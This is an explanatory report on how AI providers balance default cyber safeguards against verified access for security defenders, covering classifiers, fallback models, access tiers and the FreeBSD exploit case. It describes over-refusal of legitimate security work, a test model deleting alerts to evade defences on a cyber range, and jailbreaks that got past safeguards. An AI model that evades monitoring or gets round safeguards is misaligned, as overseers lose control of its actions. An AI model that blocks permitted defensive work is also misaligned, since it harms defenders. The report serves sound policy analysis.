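# Default safeguards and verified defender access for cyber-capable AI models

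## Why the same request can be defence or attack

Some AI models can now find software flaws and write code that exploits them. Defenders want this ability so they can fix flaws before attackers find them, while attackers want it for theft, espionage and sabotage. Companies that offer these models therefore have to decide how much security work a model should do, and for whom. Since February 2026, providers have used two arrangements. Default safeguards are the refusals, automated blocks, monitoring and account rules that apply to every user without special approval. Verified access lets a user work with fewer of these restrictions once the provider has checked their identity and purpose and approved them.

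It is hard to decide whether to answer a request because the wording often doesn't show what the person means to do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break its security. A programmer may make this request to repair a product before release. Someone else may copy the code that runs on a stranger's server, call it "my code", and use the same list of flaws to break in.

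A request to find flaws in "my" code may be defensive even if the code belongs to someone else. Much of the world's important software is open source, meaning that anyone may read its code, and honest researchers have good reason to search other people's programs for flaws, as they do all the time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, traces the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks to such flaws and notes that one flaw in Log4j, a widely used component, put millions of systems at risk overnight in 2021.

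### One flaw, from discovery to patch

A case from March 2026 shows how closely defensive and offensive uses follow each other. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched for flaws in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. They examined the part that lets computers share files over a network. They put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and started Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. Their instruction amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting bug. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, read the code, guessed what might go wrong, and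 ran the program to test the guess. A final copy discarded the trivial findings.

The search found a 17-year-old mistake in the code that checks who is connecting. The program copied part of an incoming message into a space in memory that had room for 96 more bytes, but the only length check allowed up to 400. A sender could therefore overwrite 304 bytes of adjacent memory with data of their choice. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it, because the maintainers have had no days to fix it.

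An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. The Anthropic team had asked for one in the same run: "please write exploits so we can submit the highest severity ones". After several hours with no further human help, the model produced a working exploit. The exploit rearranged fragments of code already in FreeBSD so that they added the attacker's key to the list of keys that open the administrator's account. The full sequence was too long for one message, so the model split it across six. Anyone on the internet could have used the exploit to take complete control of a vulnerable server without a password.

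A defender may want a working exploit because it can show whether a flaw is dangerous. Carlini and colleagues might have judged the flaw harmless from reading the code, since compilers usually place a guard value in memory that exposes this kind of overwriting. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the guard was missing there. An exploit also helps to convince the people who must fix the flaw. When Anthropic reported a batch of flaws in the Firefox browser earlier in 2026, the Firefox team said that detailed proofs of concept, small test cases and proposed patches made the reports trustworthy. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that many AI-written bug reports have wasted maintainers' time, but that Mozilla's engineers could reproduce each of these problems quickly and began to put in fixes within hours.

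A developer who signs as markj (2026) made FreeBSD's small repair in *rpcsec_gss* by adding a check that the message fits the space it is copied into. FreeBSD (2026) announced the flaw and the repair on 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The Anthropic team published its account of the exploit on 7 April, after the repair.

Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes, then exploit the many machines whose owners have not installed the update. Researchers call a flaw an N-day when it is public and patched but still open on such machines. According to the timeline in Calif's *MAD Bugs*, outside researchers asked Claude for an exploit of the FreeBSD flaw on the morning of 29 March, three days after the announcement, and had a working one that afternoon. Anthropic later tested the same skill by giving 18 Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, which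 produced 8 working exploits. An attacker must still find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection, but writing the exploit used to be the slow part of a campaign.

Critics dispute how much of the FreeBSD discovery was new. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that MIT had fixed the same mistake in its own branch of the shared code in 2007, and argues that the model merely retrieved that fix from its training data. This is a fair objection to using the case as proof of original research, but it matters less for misuse, because the flaw gave access to FreeBSD servers whether the model remembered it or discovered it.

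### Permission is outside the conversation

Writing exploits is one of several legitimate jobs that look like crime out of context. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. A red team simulates attackers, with permission, to test an organisation's defences as a whole, including whether anyone notices the intrusion. Malware analysts take harmful software apart to learn what it does and how to remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, lists all three among the uses the company intends to support, along with research into how attackers evade detection.

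Dual-use activities are security work that serves both defenders and attackers. Prohibited activity is work that a provider blocks for every user, vetted or not, such as building ransomware for use. The boundary between the two depends on facts the provider cannot see. OpenAI's rules forbid even dual-use work when the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. A penetration tester's authorisation is a contract with the network's owner, but an attacker can also claim in a request to have one.

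Providers still have several tools for acting on a request, but each must rely largely on the text. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with most dual-use questions and to refuse destructive actions on other people's systems. A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and flags or blocks those that look dangerous. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one picks out anything about cybersecurity, then a slower one reasons about the content and sorts it by risk.

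A false block is a legitimate request that a safeguard stops, whether by refusing it or by sending it to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the documentation for developers, says that suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex went to GPT-5.2 instead, and warns that some legitimate work would too. OpenAI tested its slower classifier on deliberately difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. The classifier caught 77.8% of the risky user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. Ordinary traffic would give different rates, and OpenAI accepted the errors in order to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. If anything, the scores understate the problem for defenders, because the classifier was meant to recognise risky content regardless of who requested it. Stopping a penetration tester's advanced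 request would therefore have counted as a success.

Safeguards also fail by letting forbidden requests through. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In about ten hours of testing GPT-5.3-Codex, testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, produced a single jailbreak message that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 tries per request. (One of the classifier's scores is the same number by coincidence.) None of these tools work on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the provider's controls.

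### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Security research has always involved requests that could serve either defence or attack. For a long time skill limited the damage, because few people could find a serious flaw and fewer could exploit it, whatever they intended. As late as March 2026, Anthropic reported that its models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, but in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, it turned the flaws into exploits only twice, and only in a test version of the browser without some of its normal protections. Anthropic thought this gap favoured defenders but did not expect it to last very long.

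It lasted about a month, until Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete exploit the next morning. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, so an outside measurement is valuable.

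AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network on which people or models can practise attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attacker's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which include mapping the network, stealing passwords, reverse-engineering programs and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

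In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, so the ability was no longer confined to one company.

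More computation helps too. The institute's earlier study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found steady gains as the models were given more of it, with no levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the most AISI allowed.

However, the range was an easier target than a well-run company. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The network was small, and the model started with access to it. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at RAND also call for tests with active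 defenders.

OpenAI's system card gives a hint of how much that could matter, though for an older and weaker model. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the company's range scenarios but failed the one in which tripping too many defences locked the attacker out. At first it got round the alarms by finding a stray key and deleting the alerts, but after OpenAI closed that gap, its further attempts failed. The AISI result is therefore strong evidence about the many poorly defended networks but weak evidence about the rest.

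### The two-part answer of February 2026

OpenAI announced its answer on 5 February 2026, before any of those range results, and published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability, as a precaution, because the company's tests could no longer rule it out. The announcement combined better safeguards for all users with Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot programme for people doing defensive work.

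OpenAI combined refusal training with the automated monitoring described above for all users. Users who needed to do riskier security work could verify their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and a smaller group could ask for still more permissive models by invitation. Approved users were still banned from stealing data, making or spreading malware, and testing systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defenders to use its models.

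The pilot responded to a complaint that OpenAI had acknowledged when it released the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that security teams ran into restrictions when they imitated attackers, analysed malware or stress-tested critical infrastructure. OpenAI also expected many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. In the system card, it put the emphasis at launch on hindering attackers, but expected helping defenders to become central in the medium term as the capabilities spread.

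People who accept the same facts about dual use disagree about how much to rely on default safeguards and how much on verified access. Some would offer a strong model to everyone, with default safeguards strict enough to stop most serious misuse. Others would loosen those safeguards for defenders who have proved who they are and what they do, because strict defaults also block the people who repair software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which a provider gives its strongest model to selected organisations first so that they can fix critical software before similar models spread. Critics of all these restrictions argue that attackers will evade them or switch to open-weight models, while honest defenders face delays and refusals.

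## The case for strong default safeguards on a model open to all

Most of what people want from a capable AI model does not involve breaking into computers. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says that the models it released on 9 November helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also says the models designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. These are a seller's claims, but they suggest what the public would lose if a provider kept such a model for a few vetted organisations. Supporters of strong default safeguards would release the model to everyone and block the dangerous cyber work.

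Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. The blogger thezvi, who reviewed the safety document for the pair, reports that the safeguards are the only difference. Anthropic first split a model this way in June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until then it had offered models of this strength only through Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations, which had just grown from about 50 members to about 200.

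Defenders have reason to want a public release too. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), argued that a capability held by 200 organisations hardly changes the industry. Once everyone can point the model at their own code, he said, defenders can work as fast as attackers. His argument holds only for the security work that Fable's safeguards allow, though this includes finding and fixing many ordinary flaws.

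When a safeguard applies to all users equally, the provider also does not need to find out who each user is. A student or a volunteer who maintains free software can use the model on the day of release without applying for access. An attacker cannot use a forged company letter to get around the block, because it applies regardless of credentials. Rules based on identity are hard to apply to the general public. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it could not tell which users were the foreign nationals excluded by new US export controls.

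The argument depends on the safeguards holding, since anyone who got past all of them would have something close to Mythos. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to deny attackers the abilities that only its strongest models have, and accepts that Fable will help with routine tasks that many weaker models can also do. It reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the June launch turned up no universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, also tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and expects people to find some.

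### How the layers work

Any single safeguard can fail, so Anthropic uses several, and an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Refusal training comes first because it shapes the model before anyone uses it. Anthropic trains Fable to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to do the same, and gives credential theft as an example of what it should refuse. A user may still disguise a request well enough to get an answer, so both companies add classifiers.

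Fable's classifiers run on every request. They check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, stored memories and material from connected services, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder may therefore be blocked because of a file that another person wrote. The classifiers also check the model's output and can cut off an answer partway through.

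Like OpenAI, Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Its classifiers block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra blocks would frustrate users.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one specific behaviour. If the classifiers blocked only dangerous requests, even a jailbreak this narrow would give an attacker something dangerous. With a wide margin, it is more likely to yield something harmless, such as a flaw that other models could have found. Anthropic considers the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June to be minor ones of this kind.

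Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that when a classifier blocks a cyber request to Fable 5.2, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. According to the help page for the earlier Fable models, the system reruns the blocked request on Opus in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another block because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

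If users turn off the hand-over, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Developers who connect their software to Claude through its API have to set up the hand-over themselves. If they don't, a blocked request returns a reason for stopping instead of an answer, and a program working unattended on a long task may halt partway through.

The hand-over makes a wide safety margin more tolerable, because a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer from a model that ranked just below Fable 5 in June. Someone who wants an exploit gains much less, because the Opus models also block exploitation work by default, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

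This works only if the replacement model is weaker. Anthropic says that the replacement used by its biology safeguards cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable could. The same reasoning may explain why cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8 even though Anthropic has the newer Opus 5.5. In an Anthropic test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, close to the 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

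The hand-over to an older model may protect the public from Fable's abilities while leaving the individual user with a model that is easier to attack. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every attack that succeeded did so on the replacement model.

### Monitoring and stored conversations

An attacker can divide an intrusion into small questions that each look harmless, so Anthropic also monitors use of Fable 5.2 across many requests for patterns of misuse. To do this, it keeps all traffic to the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms. According to CyberScoop, the company says it will not use these records to train new models or for any purpose other than safety.

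Businesses that handle confidential material may dislike the retention rules even if they never ask a security question. The research firm Forrester warns in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring now sits close to potential government visibility. An Anthropic spokesperson told CyberScoop that the rules serve the company's safeguards and are unrelated to the White House order on sharing new models with the government. Anthropic is also testing a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure and runs the automated monitoring there. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe are among the first users, and eligible customers can go without retention until they adopt the system.

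Monitoring lets a provider act against an account as well as a single message. Anthropic has a Safeguards team that looks for misuse, responds to threats and enforces the company's policies. Monitoring is harder to make effective on a model open to all, because someone who loses one account can try to open another. To prevent that, the provider would need to know more about its users, but strong defaults are attractive partly because they avoid such checks.

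OpenAI's standard safeguards of February 2026 had a similar structure, including the hand-over from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. But OpenAI wanted its model to help with most dual-use questions, while Anthropic set out to block the riskier dual-use work for every Fable user. OpenAI may have aimed to block less partly because GPT-5.3-Codex was an earlier and weaker model, so a request its safeguards missed would have done less harm.

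### What Fable blocks and what it allows

In July 2026, after restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published detailed lists of what its classifiers should and should not block. The company sorted cyber work into four categories by risk and meant to block the two riskiest, which it calls prohibited use and high-risk dual use.

Prohibited use covers work that helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. It includes ransomware, data-wiping programs, attacks that knock services offline, and sabotage of power, water or medical equipment. It also includes nearly all work on making, spreading and remotely controlling malware. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise some of these techniques. A red team, for example, may need to evade a company's antivirus software. Anthropic blocked these techniques anyway because real attackers use them often and they can do great harm.

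Anthropic's high-risk dual-use category covers the daily work of many security professionals, including penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty hunting. It also covers the individual steps of an intrusion, which are getting in by an unexpected route, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and writing exploits. Security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems are included as well. Because a classifier cannot check who is doing the work or who authorised it, Anthropic planned to block all of this on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users.

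On the Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic would already lift the block on high-risk dual use for defenders whose applications it approved, but not the block on prohibited use.

Finding vulnerabilities was harder to categorize, so Anthropic based the rule on what other models could do. If widely available models could find a flaw, Fable 5 could help find and fix it, since blocking would deny attackers little. If only a model of Fable's strength or a top human expert could find it, the classifiers were to block the request. The rule is a sensible measure of added danger, but it is hard to apply. Nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find before finding it, and the boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

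The other two categories were low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign use. Anthropic did not consider low-risk dual use very concerning, but it still blocked a large fraction of these requests as part of the safety margin. Benign use included debugging, installing patches, configuring firewalls, investigating incidents and teaching, and any block on these was likely to be a mistake.

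Anthropic has since relaxed the rule on finding flaws. The safety document for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, says that users may use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, although Anthropic still meant to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before. In October, *Cyber Verification Program* listed what every user of Anthropic's public models could do without special approval: review code for security, work out how an attacker might threaten a system, patch known problems, find vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort through security alerts.

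Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit generation and penetration testing. Users may also have trouble with compiled programs, which a machine can run but which come without human-readable source code. Malware usually reaches analysts in this form. Anthropic put taking malware apart on its benign list in July, but warned in October that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis on the public models. The safeguards can therefore interrupt work that Anthropic intends to allow.

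Under the current rules, a maintainer dealing with the FreeBSD flaw from March could ask Fable to search the source code, explain the missing length check and write the repair. The maintainer could not ask for a working exploit, although the attempt to write one revealed how dangerous the flaw was. As a partial way round this restriction, customers on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, which scans code and tracks repairs, without joining the verification programme.

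### The price in false blocks

Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published at the June launch, that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If so, most people could use the model without noticing the safeguards, as the case for a public release requires. But the average includes sessions unrelated to security, such as writing a letter or planning a budget, and it counts biology safeguards as well as security ones. People who do security work are blocked far more often. According to Anthropic's help page, Fable 5 and 5.1 can assist with routine cyber tasks, but users "should expect high fallback rates".

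The safeguards also interfered with programming tasks. In the Terminal-Bench test, a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's safety document, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and were passed to Opus 4.8 partway through. For Fable 5.1, paddo found a 5.1-point gap between its score and that of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic attributed to the cyber safeguards. The two share one underlying model, so any difference in their abilities must come from the restrictions. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

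Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its cyber classifiers blocked harmless requests more often than its biology classifiers did. Anthropic charges for requests that a biology classifier or either of two other classifiers stops before the model has written anything. It says it does so because these categories had its lowest rates of false blocks as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not among them, and Anthropic does not charge for cyber requests stopped at that stage.

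The frequency of safeguard interventions has moved in both directions. At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a newly reported bypass, and admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic said that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the same improvement as a 60% reduction in false positives, which is a different measure because interventions can also include correctly flagged requests.

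Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds, in early testing on its own products: the claude.ai website, the programming tool Claude Code, and Cowork. It also says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is right, Anthropic has made the classifiers more accurate, and users have gained without any help to attackers. But blocks would also fall if the classifiers let more dangerous requests through, so the drop is good news only if the robustness claim, which also comes from Anthropic, is true.

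The 60% reduction is relative to Fable 5.1, so it cannot be used on its own to work out how often Fable 5.2 blocks a request. If Fable 5.1 blocked 50 of every 1,000 cyber requests, Fable 5.2 blocks 20. If Fable 5.1 blocked 500, Fable 5.2 blocks 200, and a security team would still find it hard to use. Anthropic counted all blocks, so the share that were mistakes is also unknown. The results might differ on the API, which was not among the three products. The two 60% reductions cannot be combined into an 84% reduction from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, because the first applied only to some users and counted interventions per session.

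An average also doesn't show who benefits, and most of the improvement may have gone to programmers whose ordinary work used to set off the classifiers by accident. Penetration testers would gain nothing from that, because Fable still blocks penetration testing on purpose. Le Goff similarly notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the overall figure doesn't tell users how likely the model is to refuse their own request. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which someone asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to make an application harder to attack. Although the request was plainly defensive, Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

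## The case for loosening safeguards for verified defenders

Fable deliberately blocks penetration testing, so supporters of verified access want the provider to consider who sent a request as well as its content. If the provider knows who holds an account and what work they do, it can loosen the safeguards for that account, log its activity and revoke the access if the user abuses it.

Defenders want looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. It is less clear how much the refusals hinder their work. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps says that a less restricted model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of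 occasional effort. But he credits better reasoning as well as fewer refusals, and SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 responds to approved users and under the default safeguards when asked for a working exploit. The exploit was for a critical flaw that the makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, disclosed in December 2025. Under the default safeguards, the system either flagged the conversation or refused and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a server runs an affected version. For an approved user, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable server and an exploit to run against it. A defender can use these to check that a patch closes the hole.

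OpenAI then asked the model to try the exploit on a live web address. GPT-5.5 declined even for the approved user. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, built a tool and tested it on the practice server. Neither request contained any evidence of permission. The answers differed because of the access OpenAI had given the account, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well OpenAI checked the account holder.

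OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argues that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It proposes that everyone should have general models with safeguards, and that people who can prove more about themselves should get more access. The company did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use clear criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate the decisions over time.

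The word "practical" refers to scale, since no company can study every security team in the world by hand. "Appropriate" refers to fairness, because small organisations face attacks too and many have no contacts at an AI company. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) mentions organisations with no round-the-clock security team to respond when someone discloses a flaw on a Friday night. However, the first organisations it names as signing up are mostly large banks and technology companies, including JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and NVIDIA. Smaller specialists such as Calif and Trail of Bits appear as grant recipients.

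### OpenAI's programme from the pilot to Blue and Red

In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the February pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher levels for defenders willing to undergo further checks. Those at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. The model could also reverse-engineer compiled programs, which malware analysts have to do. OpenAI first released it to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

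In May, OpenAI grouped its security models and tools under the name Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as a direct challenge to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. At the time, OpenAI offered three levels of access: GPT-5.5 with default safeguards, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, it reorganised the two levels for approved users as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Blue and Red loosen different safeguards. OpenAI said at the launch that Blue removes the automated screening around a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. That model is still trained to refuse some requests, such as penetration testing of live systems. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer of them. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, the Red model completed 95.0%, compared with 2.0% for Blue and 1.5% for a user without approval.

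Red also offers more capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and turning them into exploits. An attacker who got through the vetting would now have a more capable model as well as a more permissive one, so the vetting matters more than it did in the spring.

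By September the programme was much larger than the pilot. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, compared with about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing in June. The totals are not directly comparable, because Blue users still meet many refusals, but OpenAI had clearly reached more defenders. It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, which it aimed for them to use within six months.

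Access has not widened for everyone. The August announcement said that both tiers were available to approved individuals. OpenAI's current help page says that individuals may apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Individual researchers can therefore no longer apply for the most permissive models, which have become more capable in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with a policy of widening access as trust grows.

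### Anthropic's programme from one level to three

Anthropic first mentioned the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) in a footnote to its April page on Project Glasswing. The company was about to add new safeguards to an Opus model, and it promised that security professionals whose work the safeguards would block could apply to the programme. The programme was free, had a single level, and covered only Opus and Sonnet, not Mythos.

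In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the company intended to give many more organisations Mythos-class capabilities for specific defensive tasks. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explained why this required care. Anthropic sees the greatest risk when users can instruct the model directly, because they can steer it towards harm much more easily than someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert. The company therefore started by building Mythos into security products, and said direct access through the CVP would follow.

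On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and the CVP into one programme with three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move to the least restricted tier and need no new approval for the models they already use. All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines how much security work those models will do. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its specialised cyber models out of Blue.

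| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Individuals? | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Code review, sorting and assessing flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals, companies, governments | Yes, from age 18 | None stated | None stated |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses and other enterprises | No, apart from exceptions | None stated | None stated |
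| CVP Defense Access | Security operations, malware analysis, incident response, assessing and validating flaws | Organisations and individuals | Yes | No default limit | Two days |
| CVP Red Team Access | Defense work plus penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations whose testers do offensive work | No | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| CVP Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or flight software | No | 25 | None set; longer than Red Team |

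Anthropic attributes the delays in Red Team reviews to high demand. An organisation waiting for access to an upper tier can use a lower one if it already qualifies for it. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Each applicant must describe what it cannot do with Red Team Access and show that it is authorised to test critical infrastructure systems. Running such systems is not enough to qualify.

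### What providers check before approval

Both companies start by checking the applicant's identity. In April, OpenAI asked individuals for a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic asks for the physical document and may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations give Anthropic their legal name, address and registration number. Both providers require an administrator to submit a company's application.

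Purpose is harder to establish. Everyone who applies to the CVP describes their security work, and for Defense Access Anthropic relies heavily on that description. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent find credited to it in a public register of vulnerabilities. A company's own red team needs proof that the company runs a serious security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. Its application must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and include evidence of skill, such as professional certifications.

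These checks establish that an applicant is a real tester with real clients, but they cannot establish that every later request concerns a system the tester is authorized to attack. The providers rely on the applicant's promise to target only authorized systems, and on monitoring to catch people who break it.

Meeting the listed requirements does not guarantee approval either. OpenAI considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. In October, Anthropic said that it considered an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, whereas OpenAI counts defence organisations and law enforcement bodies among Daybreak's users. Two companies with similar aims can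 therefore reach opposite decisions about the same applicant. Access still depends a good deal on the companies' own judgement, although OpenAI hoped to base its system on objective criteria.

Some honest defenders will fail the checks. In July, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

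### Conditions that come with access

An approved account is worth stealing because the thief gets its permissions. Ordinary two-step login gives limited protection, since a fake login page can collect both the password and the one-time code. Phishing-resistant login relies on something a fake page can't collect, such as a small hardware key plugged into the computer. OpenAI required stronger account security from 1 June for individuals using its most permissive models. From 1 September it required hardware keys for every individual account in Daybreak. Organisations with trusted access could instead attest in May that their own login system was resistant to phishing.

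Programs usually log in with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account, and anyone who copies the key can use it. Anthropic therefore currently requires Defense Access users to replace their keys at least every seven days. They must also use some form of two-step login. From 15 December 2026, they will need phishing-resistant login and will no longer be able to use static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends a system that checks each program's identity and then gives it a temporary pass. A hospital or small software project with scripts built around API keys will have to rework those scripts to keep its access.

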